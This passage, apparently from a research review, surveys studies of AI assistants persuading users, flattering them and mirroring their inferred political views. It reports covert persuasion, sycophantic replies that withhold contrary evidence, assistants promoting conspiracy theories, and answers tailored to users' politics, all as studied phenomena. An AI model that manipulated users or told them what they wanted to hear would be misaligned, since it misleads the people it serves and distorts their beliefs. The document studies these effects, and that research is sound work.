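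The persuasion also affected how much money people gave away. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.

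These figures give a rough estimate of h, the share of the gap that users close in each round of the two-equation model. If the average participant started 50 points away from the assistant's position, one conversation closed about a quarter of the gap at first but only 4% in the longer run. An assistant would have to raise the subject repeatedly to keep that share near a quarter.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

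People seldom ask an assistant to change their minds about politics. If it has a slant, they will mostly encounter it while asking about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this more realistic situation by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
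- Some used an unmodified chatbot.
- The rest used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect probably had little time to fade.

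Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, since a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate. The result also fits Tadepalli's argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that studies have found strong effects without matching evidence of similar persuasion outside them.

A one-point effect could still matter in the long run. If it kept growing at the same rate without fading, it would reach six or seven points in a year. The true total would probably be smaller because persuasion fades, although people who keep using a slanted assistant renew their exposure, as regular viewers of a news channel do. The one-point figure is also an average that includes people who may hardly have discussed the policy, so someone who often consults an assistant about the same political issue might move further.

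### Suggested words and selected facts

An assistant can influence users without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

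*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) found the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about a public issue while an assistant suggested completions that favoured one side, and their attitudes moved toward that side. The issues included the death penalty, standardised testing in schools and voting rights for people with serious criminal convictions. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, told Science News that few people realise chatbots are influencing them in this way (*AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*).

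*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this could happen even when writers think for themselves. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but a biased assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. They rewrote its suggestions in their own tone and added their own experiences, which made the assistant's framing part of their own reasoning. The study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect, and its explanation may not apply to predictive text without a political slant.

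Selected facts can also change beliefs without an explicit attempt to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI model. When researchers removed the instruction to persuade but let the model supply facts and counterarguments, belief still fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when the model was told to persuade. Telling participants in advance that the model would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken the effect.

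A warning about political bias may work better than a warning about persuasion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) gave some Americans information suggesting that ChatGPT leaned left or right, and found that this made it less persuasive. But users who don't notice a slant have no reason to discount it.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Both sides could change people's beliefs substantially. Participants rated the model promoting the conspiracy as more informative and collaborative than the one debunking it, and came away trusting AI more. Training an assistant on ratings like these would push it toward promoting conspiracy theories.

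However, telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less able to promote conspiracy theories. The same instruction would probably do less to reduce slant on an issue like rent limits, because each side has plenty of accurate facts to choose from.

### When an assistant agrees

Outside experiments on persuasion, assistants often adapt to the person asking. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, reversed their position on 16.9% of matched questions when the wording changed from one side's preferred terms to the other's. Closed models did so on 4.2%.

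In an election experiment reported by Smithsonian magazine, American voters spent about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Talking to a chatbot that supported their preferred candidate strengthened voters' existing attitudes. But Trump supporters also moved almost four points toward Harris after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot, and Harris supporters moved more than two points toward Trump after talking to a pro-Trump one.

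Those chatbots had instructions to take a side. Rathje and colleagues included standard models in a 2025 study of four highly polarised political issues. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the standard models did not affect attitudes, while models made explicitly sycophantic or anti-sycophantic sometimes did. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* reports that talking to the sycophantic models made people's attitudes more extreme and certain. Participants also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards, and they preferred the sycophantic replies.

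The effects may be larger when a conversation concerns the user's own behaviour. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every writer to be at fault, but on average the models responded that the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

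They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined that it was theirs, and got either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic reply. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic assistant for eight rounds. The differences below are on seven-point scales.

| Effect of sycophancy | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
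|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the responses | 9% higher | 9% higher |

In both experiments, people also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. The non-sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view more often. The sycophantic replies may therefore have influenced people partly by leaving that person out, as well as by praising the user.

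Withholding contrary evidence also seems to explain the results of *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, in which people tried to find a hidden rule for sets of three numbers. Ordinary GPT-5.1 performed much like a version instructed to give only examples that fitted the user's guess. With the instructed version, 8.4% of people found the rule and average confidence rose by 9.5 points. When the model gave examples that contradicted the guess, 14.1% found the rule and average confidence fell by 20.6 points. The difference in success could be due to chance, but the difference in confidence was large.

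### An agreeable assistant that reduced polarisation

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether agreement pushes people's decisions further apart. In March 2026 they recruited about 1,500 Americans, each of whom completed 10 tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, investing, forecasting a company's earnings and rating a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. Most involved real money.

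After reading about a task, participants said which of two directions they were leaning. They then decided either without help or after chatting for up to four minutes with an assistant running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The researchers designed the assistant's ordinary instructions to imitate products such as ChatGPT. A more sycophantic version was also instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Each participant worked on different tasks with no help, with the ordinary assistant and with the sycophantic one.

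The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic. It flattered participants and agreed with them, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported their leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann measured polarisation as the gap between the average decisions of people who had leaned up (for instance, toward giving a stranger more money) and people who had leaned down. The change in that gap is

change in polarisation = effect on people leaning up − effect on people leaning down

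The table gives the effects compared with no assistant, in standard deviations of people's unaided decisions.

| | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting share of considerations | 62% | 77% |
| Effect on people leaning up | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Effect on people leaning down | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Change in polarisation | −0.216 | −0.033 |

The gap was 1.03 standard deviations without an assistant, and the ordinary assistant closed about a fifth of it. The more sycophantic version left the gap almost unchanged, so its users ended up further apart than those of the ordinary assistant, but not further apart than people with no assistant.

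The ordinary assistant reduced the estimated gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, and 10 of those reductions were at least marginally significant. The only increase that was at least marginally significant was in a task about how much to pay for coffee. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

The assistant may have supplied enough useful information to outweigh its bias. Suppose it raises five points, three that support the user's leaning and two that oppose it. If the user had already thought of all three supporting points but neither of the opposing ones, the only new points oppose the user's leaning. Users may also discount praise because they expect it from a chatbot.

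The other results mostly fit this explanation. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary assistant reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The share of supporting considerations predicted the assistant's effect on polarisation better than flattery did, so its choice of content seems to have mattered more than its tone. The effect was no larger in tasks where people deliberated for longer, so extra thinking time doesn't explain it. More sycophancy widened the gap, which is the opposite of what should have happened if participants had been reacting against obvious flattery.

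Random changes of mind may account for part of the 0.22 figure. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so anyone who changed their answer had to switch to the other one, and even random switching of this kind tends to bring opposing groups together. When Conlon and Schwardmann used participants' stated certainty for those tasks instead of their choices, the overall reduction was 0.13 standard deviations.

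The assistant also made people more certain of their final decisions, an effect that a study measuring only the decisions would have missed. Some of that added certainty was probably justified, since the ordinary version made people more accurate. But the more sycophantic version raised certainty further while seeming to improve accuracy less, which looks more like the overconfidence in the number puzzle.

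The reduction in polarisation surprised most specialists. In a survey of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 85% correctly expected the assistant to be sycophantic. But 82% predicted that such an assistant would increase polarisation, and only 10% predicted a reduction as large as the one Conlon and Schwardmann found. Only six expected the assistant to bring decisions closer together and sycophancy itself to push them apart.

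An assistant that leans toward the user's view can still move the user toward the middle if its own position is less extreme than the user's, as in the two-equation model.

### Does the market favour more sycophancy?

The experiment would be less reassuring if its assistant were unusually restrained or if users wanted a more flattering one. To check the first possibility, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction.

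Newer models were not clearly worse either. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy had risen only slightly since 2024, and that rise could be due to chance. Even if it continued, models would take about ten years to reach the level of the more sycophantic version. This comparison covers only first replies to questions about economic decisions, so it could miss models that give in after a user repeatedly objects.

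Participants also did not prefer the more sycophantic version. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task, though this difference was only marginally significant. They preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o by much larger margins.

Participants were also more likely to want help with tasks where they later found the assistant useful, and they didn't seek it out where it was more polarising. People who used AI at least weekly moved back from their initial leaning more than other participants did, so heavy users did not seem especially vulnerable.

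These ratings may differ from those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, where people preferred the sycophantic assistant, because the two studies compared different levels of sycophancy. In the experiment about real conflicts, Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant, which endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did, with a less agreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann started with an assistant like the commercial ones and made it more agreeable. Both results would make sense if approval rises with sycophancy up to roughly the level of commercial models and then falls slightly.

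If so, approval training would make a blunt assistant more agreeable, but only up to a point. Today's assistants might be near that point because companies have already adjusted them to what users like, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest. This would be a form of following, though of how much agreement users want rather than of their political opinions.

Users' preferences could also depend on the subject, since people have a reason to value correction when deciding how to invest but may mainly want support when describing a quarrel. This would fit Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that users of a public comparison site favoured validation most strongly when they made moral or interpersonal claims. A minority may also want much more flattery than average, like the susceptible users in the simulations by Williams and colleagues.

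### Why the experiments disagree about influence

The studies also differ in what they compared, which helps explain why agreement seems harmful in some and harmless in others.

| Study | Subject | Main comparison | Outcome | Contact with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, second experiment | User's own conflict | Less agreeable assistant | Judgments and intentions | Eight rounds |
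| *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* | Number puzzle | Other kinds of feedback | Success and confidence | Three rounds |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decisions | No assistant | Choices | About three minutes per task |
| Velez and colleagues | Economic policy | Unmodified chatbot | Political attitudes | Eight weeks |

The comparison group probably matters most. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment about real conflicts, people rated how right they had been at roughly 5.2 out of 7 after talking to the sycophantic assistant and 4.2 after talking to the less agreeable one. The experiment had no group without an assistant, so it can't show whether people would have rated themselves 4.2 on their own, which would mean sycophancy made them more self-righteous, or 5.2, which would mean the sycophantic assistant changed nothing and the less agreeable one made them reconsider. It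 does show that a developer's choice between the two assistants affects users.

The experiments also differed in how much contrary information the assistant gave. In the number puzzle, ordinary GPT-5.1 gave users little reason to doubt their guesses, whereas the assistant in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment still devoted 38% of its considerations to the other side. Agreement may therefore do the most harm when users depend on the assistant for evidence and it supplies only one side.

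Political identity and personal pride may also change how people respond. Conlon and Schwardmann's moral tasks mostly involved modest sums of money and strangers, so few participants would have felt that a decision reflected on their character. They acknowledge that sycophancy may be more polarising in politics or in conflicts between groups. The standard models in Rathje and colleagues' study didn't shift attitudes even on highly polarised issues, which is some evidence against this in politics.

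Studies that measure choices instead of attitudes can find different effects, but not consistently larger or smaller ones. In the experiment in Cheung's *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found AI advisers more convincing, trustworthy and sycophantic than human ones, but neither kind of advice changed how much they donated. Hackenburg and colleagues' model did increase donations, but they had told it to raise money for a particular charity.

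In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk with an assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and household finances. The assistant generally recommended spending less, and its advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending. But it hardly changed how they understood or explained inflation. A survey of opinions could therefore miss some of an assistant's influence on its users.

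The effect of longer use is harder to assess. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the assistant's effect was similar in the first and last five tasks, but participants typically finished the whole study in an hour, and their conversations averaged about nine messages. The spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated could take up to 100 rounds to develop. Velez and colleagues followed people for eight weeks, but their modified chatbot argued against its users. An assistant that kept agreeing for that long could have a quite different effect.

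## Do assistants hold the opinions that their users' approval would favour?

Most assistants' default answers to political questions please liberals more than conservatives, although a balanced answer would win more approval from an evenly divided public. The average American newspaper's slant, by contrast, was close to the one that would have sold the most copies. But assistants do adapt to individual users. In an experiment that randomly assigned users' politics, GPT-5.5's answers about abortion differed by 3.6 points on a ten-point scale between strongly liberal and strongly conservative users.

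### Approval from each side

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected ratings that allow a rough version of the newspaper test. They chose 20 American issues that depend on values, such as abortion, gun control and immigration, and adapted ten questions about each from Reddit posts. Some questions were neutral and others had a strong political or emotional charge.

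Five models answered all 200 questions with minimal instructions. GPT 5.4 also wrote three answers to each question, bringing the total to 1,600: one for each side of the issue, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The researchers then recruited 7,434 Americans, who gave their position on four issues and rated one answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. Each person responded to seven statements per answer, such as "I approve of this AI response", for a total of 208,152 ratings. The researchers released the data as PARETO.

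Stray and colleagues define neutrality by approval instead of content. They first set aside any answer that another answer beats with one side without doing worse with the other. Of the answers that remain, the neutral one has the smallest value of

|approval from one side − approval from the other side|

Under this definition, a refusal that annoys both sides equally isn't neutral, because other answers would please both sides more.

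The table gives average approval on a scale from 0 (everyone strongly disagreed with "I approve of this AI response") to 1 (everyone strongly agreed). The two sides are the people who took the more conservative or more liberal position on each issue, regardless of their general politics.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
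| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The default answers of every model except Grok drew clearly more approval from liberals than from conservatives. But on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most models' default answers pleased conservatives more. The balanced answer came closest to neutrality on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other answer did so on more than three.

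### Which audience would choose these answers?

Suppose a developer always picks the answer with the highest average approval, and a share x of the raters is on the liberal side. GPT's default answer then has an average approval of 0.60 + 0.12x, and its balanced answer has 0.68 + 0.01x, so the developer prefers the default to the balanced answer only if x is above about 73%. The same calculation for all four of GPT's answers gives these ranges.

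| Share of raters on the liberal side | GPT answer with the highest approval |
|---|---|
| Below 22% | Conservative |
| 22% to 73% | Balanced |
| 73% to 81% | Default |
| Above 81% | Liberal |

GPT's default answers are therefore roughly what approval would select if about three-quarters of raters were on the liberal side. Because the published averages are rounded, the threshold could be anywhere from 64% to 82%. Neither side rated Gemini's or Grok's defaults above the balanced answer, so no mixture of the two sides would favour them.

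This counts against the idea that assistants simply follow the opinions of the American public as a whole, but they could still be following the people who rate them. If the paid labellers or the users who click thumbs up are mostly liberal, training on their approval would produce a lean like GPT's. Stray and colleagues did not study who rates answers during training, so we can't tell from their results whether a developer is ignoring its raters or following an unrepresentative group of them.

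The lean also lowers approval only slightly. When raters are evenly split, GPT's default answer averages 0.66 and its balanced answer averages 0.685. A gap that small would give a developer only a weak incentive to remove the lean, and other parts of training could easily outweigh that incentive.

Approval training rewards telling people what they already think more than it rewards giving everyone a balanced answer. If GPT could identify which side each person was on and argue that side, its average approval would be about 0.745. The advantage depends on what raters are asked, though. When people judged whether an answer was fair, instead of whether they approved of it, they rated balanced answers at most about 2% lower than answers that took their own side.

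How much approval an assistant gains by mirroring a user's views also varies by issue. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for the one that took their side. Some people objected to any balance, including a participant who wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

### Slant that readers can see

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge which way the answers leaned. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in the models of seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times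 that of Google's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality, and said they were more likely to consider using the model. Hall adds in *AI's Political Architecture* (2025) that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a perceived slant.

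That seems to conflict with the ratings of GPT's one-sided answers, where each side preferred the answers that took its own position. People may not notice slant in an answer they agree with, so some of the answers they called unslanted may have been slanted towards their own views. The two studies also asked about different things, quality in one and approval in the other. Both found that people on each side rate balanced or neutral answers highly, so a developer could remove the lean without losing much approval.

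### Text, raters and rules

Companies with different products and users have produced assistants that mostly lean the same way. If each company were following its own users' opinions, we might expect the assistants to vary more, as newspapers in different towns do. The similarity suggests a common cause, which might be the text that models learn from, the kind of people who rate answers, or the aims that developers share.

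Training text can shift a model's politics. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) found that several open models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning ones. They then took 52,304 articles that appear in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, and trained one copy of a model on each encyclopedia's versions. Depending on the text, this extra training could largely erase the preference for left-leaning users or even reverse it. But further training on selected articles differs from pretraining on trillions of tokens, so the experiment can't show how much of a commercial assistant's political lean comes from its pretraining text.

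Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, attributes models' left-wing lean to later training instead. Developers train models to be harmless and honest, and Hagendorff argues that these aims overlap with left-wing values. An honest model will affirm the scientific consensus on climate change, which the far right is more likely to reject. A model that avoids harm will give weight to fairness and inclusion. No major developer tells its model to honour authority or tradition.

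This account plausibly explains how written rules could create a lean that nobody intended, but it doesn't show that the lean is inevitable. GPT's balanced answers were neither dishonest nor obviously harmful, and both sides approved of them almost equally. Honesty also doesn't determine whether the state should pay for school vouchers.

*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that closed models scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than open-weight ones. This could be because companies put more work into the later training of their closed models, but the two groups also differ in size, age and country of origin.

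### Owners and governments

Grok is the clearest case of an assistant whose owner has announced a political aim. xAI's leaders presented it as an alternative to assistants they considered too "woke". *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports that a 2023 audit found that Grok leaned left, and that the company promised to make it more neutral. By 2025, its answers to a fixed set of questions had moved to the right.

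Readers in the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall rated xAI's models as having the second-strongest left slant in the results published in May 2025, and by late summer Grok ranked as the most left-leaning model. Hall describes hasty changes by Musk that led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler", so its average slant didn't reliably predict what it might say on a given day. In the 2026 ratings by Stray and colleagues, Grok 4.1 had no overall lean, but its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and conservatives more on deportation.

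Timoneda's comparison of two Grok versions is more direct, because it used the same scripted conversations about abortion for both. The scale runs from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). In February 2026, when Grok 3 took a position, its answers averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. In July, Grok 4.3's answers averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 with strongly liberal users and 0.83 with strongly conservative ones. Both versions usually declined to take a position. Counting those refusals as 5 gives overall averages of 5.10 and 4.72, so an ordinary audit would have missed most of the change.

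Grok changed within months, much as CNews and Sinclair's stations did under new owners. The direction of the change fits xAI's stated aims, but Timoneda can't tell whether the company intended it or it was a side effect of other training. A shift in Grok's users or raters could also have contributed.

Governments can set a standard too. China's rules for generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values". In the United States, President Trump campaigned against "woke AI", and in July 2025 the White House required government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI. According to Stray and colleagues, AI companies responded by tuning their models using various tests of neutrality.

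OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, uses about 500 prompts with varying political slants and grades the answers for several kinds of bias. Anthropic followed in November with a test that prompts a model to argue opposing positions and compares how well it treats each. Anthropic also reported even-handedness results when it released Claude Opus 4.5. Hall objects that both companies used their own models as graders, and found that models' judgments of slant often differ from the American public's.

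The most recent independent evidence suggests that these efforts haven't removed the lean. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both came out after the companies had published their tests, and both still drew more approval from liberals. They may lean less than earlier versions did, but nobody has compared old and new models using the same set of human ratings.

### Who does the model think is asking?

Audits of political slant usually give a model a list of questions without saying who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether that matters. They asked six models survey questions, sometimes adding a phrase such as "As a conservative Republican". For the 500 questions that most divided the parties, they checked whether each answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans in real surveys.

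| Description of the asker | Share of answers closer to Democrats' (range across models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Labelling the asker as conservative moved all six models from left of centre to right of centre. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that the models treat an unidentified asker as a liberal. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. On the 30 most partisan questions, the models predicted 75% of the time that this person wanted to hear the Democrats' answer.

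If that guess were the main cause of the default lean, describing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree should have removed much of it. Those descriptions moved the answers to the right, but only about 7% as far as the conservative label did. The lean therefore seems mostly real, in that a user who reveals nothing about their politics will probably encounter it. Some of the conservative label's large effect may come from models treating "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, and Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this is likely.

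They report that models moved eight times as far for conservatives as for progressives, on a measure of distance between sets of answers. Much of this asymmetry probably arises because the models already lean left, which leaves them little room to move towards progressives and a long way to move to agree with conservatives. This left lean may also explain why Elbouanani and colleagues found models more likely to accept left-leaning users' arguments.

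### Giving users different politics at random

Timoneda's experiment revealed users' politics more naturally, over several turns of conversation. It covered 7,500 conversations with six assistants, and the scripted users for each topic differed only in a randomly assigned view. Each user described that view, asked the assistant a direct question, such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed it twice for an answer. Newspaper researchers have no experiment this clean because they can't assign readers to towns at random.

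On abortion, the assistants behaved very differently:

- GPT-5.5 took a position 93% of the time. Its answers averaged 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones.
- Google's Gemma 4 never took a position with anyone.
- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users but only about 3% of its answers to everyone else.
- DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok mostly declined, but the positions they did take moved toward the user.

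Declining the direct question didn't always keep an assistant neutral. DeepSeek and Mistral had already leaned toward users' views in their replies while the users were still explaining those views. By the last of these replies, DeepSeek averaged 2.92 with strongly conservative users and 6.91 with strongly liberal ones.

Whether the assistants agreed with users depended heavily on the topic. Every assistant sided with users about pineapple on pizza, and all of them condemned Nazism even when the user was sympathetic to it. On climate change, four assistants gave sceptics and believers almost identical answers, but Grok averaged 6.78 with strong sceptics, compared with 9.64 when the user had revealed nothing. Timoneda concludes that restraint on contested subjects is a policy, because the pizza conversations show that the assistants can mirror users. On climate change and Nazism, there may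 also be a simpler reason, which is that the formula for approval training changes a model very little when it is already nearly certain of its answer.

In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of a user's stated opinion from that of the user's political identity. They gave 13 models short news items about policy and asked for comment. Some prompts included the user's opinion, some described the user as belonging to a political group, and some did both. Three AI graders, two of them among the 13 models tested, scored the replies from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

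All 13 models shifted in response to the group label alone, so they were inferring an opinion the user had not expressed. Most also shifted toward a stated opinion, but the models that responded most to one cue tended to respond least to the other. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave answers that differed by 15.8 points between left-wing and right-wing labels, yet it moved away from stated opinions, leaning 5.2 points further left after right-wing opinions than after left-wing ones. Llama 3.3's answers differed by 4.6 points between labels and 10.3 points between stated opinions. A test using only stated opinions would have missed Kimi's strong response to labels.

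Mirroring based on a label may also be harder to notice. The share of replies that left out one side's facts rose from 9% to 28% when the user gave an opinion, but only to 20% when the prompt included a label. These percentages are approximate because the AI graders agreed only moderately with human graders.

Neither experiment shows that approval training caused the mirroring. Pretrained models also tend to agree with a user's stated view, and the researchers tested finished products.

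### Memory and long conversations

Real users seldom announce their politics before asking a question. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore had 38 American students use a chatbot for their own purposes for two weeks, making 90 queries each on average. They then gave these conversation histories to several models and compared the replies with ones written without any history.

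The test of personal advice used ten conflicts in which a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and measured how often a model's reply didn't suggest any wrongdoing. A short profile of the user, like those that assistants keep in memory, had the largest effect on most of the models. It raised the rate by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. For GPT 5.1, neither the profile nor the full history made a significant difference.

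Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user. Conversations generated by ChatGPT, with no personal details, raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini. In Zewe's account for MIT, *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content.

The content of the conversation history mattered more for political mirroring. Two models explained possible policies on ten subjects, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Giving the models a student's history made no significant difference on average, but when a model could infer the student's politics accurately, the match improved by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. The students judged GPT 4.1 Mini's guess about their politics to be at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and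 Claude's in 45%. Many of them had mainly asked for help with study, writing and everyday tasks, so people who discuss the news with an assistant might see more mirroring.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT answers differently in a new conversation when it remembers a user's political views. They gave accounts typical Republican or Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, using either ChatGPT's memory or its custom instructions, then asked eight questions about other subjects. The Republican accounts received more answers that mentioned the economy and local matters, and the Democratic accounts received more that mentioned democracy and global matters. The answers to an account with no stated views were most like those to the account with Democratic opinions in its custom instructions. The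 study was small and mostly qualitative, but like the larger audits, it found that the assistant leaned left by default and answered differently when users had revealed their politics.

### A fixed default and a different answer for each user

A simple formula shows how one model can have a default that its developer controls and still follow each user:

answer = default + m × user's position

The user's position runs from −2 (strongly conservative) to +2 (strongly liberal), and m measures mirroring. For GPT-5.5 on abortion, the default was 6.79 and Timoneda estimated m at 0.79. The formula predicts 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 5.2 for strongly conservative ones, fairly close to the actual averages of 8.40 and 4.82.

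If users on the two sides balance out, the average answer equals the default, however large m is. An audit that reports only the average could therefore give the same score to an assistant that gives everyone the same answer and one that agrees with everybody. If most users are on one side, mirroring moves the average toward them without any retraining. With users who are moderately conservative on average (−1), GPT-5.5's average answer would be about 6.0 instead of 6.8.

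For a printed newspaper, m is zero, so it can move towards its readers' views only by changing its default, and any change that pleases one group also reaches the others. An assistant's developer, by contrast, can keep a default that suits company policy, the owner or a government while individual users still get answers closer to their own views.

Fu and colleagues found evidence that a model's average political slant is largely separate from its tendency to mirror users. They gave five models a political character through the system prompt, then repeated the experiment with users' labels and opinions. The assigned character accounted for roughly 11% to 25% of the variation in where a model's answers fell, but at most 1.3% of the variation in how far users moved them. A developer that corrects its assistant's average slant this way may therefore barely change how much the assistant mirrors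 users.

Developers can also influence m, since the same assistants that sided with users about pizza did not do so about Nazism. Under OpenAI's December 2025 rules, which still applied when Timoneda tested GPT-5.5, its models should not have an agenda. Neither those rules nor Anthropic's published test of even-handedness covers how an assistant should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

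## Has the full loop been observed between assistants and users?

No study has yet observed the full loop. To observe it, researchers would have to show that an assistant changed its users' opinions, that the changed opinions altered a later version of the assistant, and that this version then moved users' opinions further. The closest attempt with real conversations found that users' topics tended to become less varied after a chatbot switched to newer models, but it doesn't show that users' opinions had shaped those models. In the laboratory, researchers have completed one cycle of a similar loop, using an image classifier instead of an assistant.

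### Topics before and after a new model

Qiu and colleagues tested their lock-in hypothesis on WildChat, a dataset from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to have their chats recorded. It contains 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users from April 2023 to April 2024. If users absorb ideas from a model and the next model learns those ideas from them, the range of ideas in users' messages should shrink, and do so faster after each new model arrives.

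The researchers used language models to list the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change". They arranged about 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch, and concentrated on the 2.5% most closely tied to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden. Their main measure is

diversity = 1 − log(average of T / t) / log T

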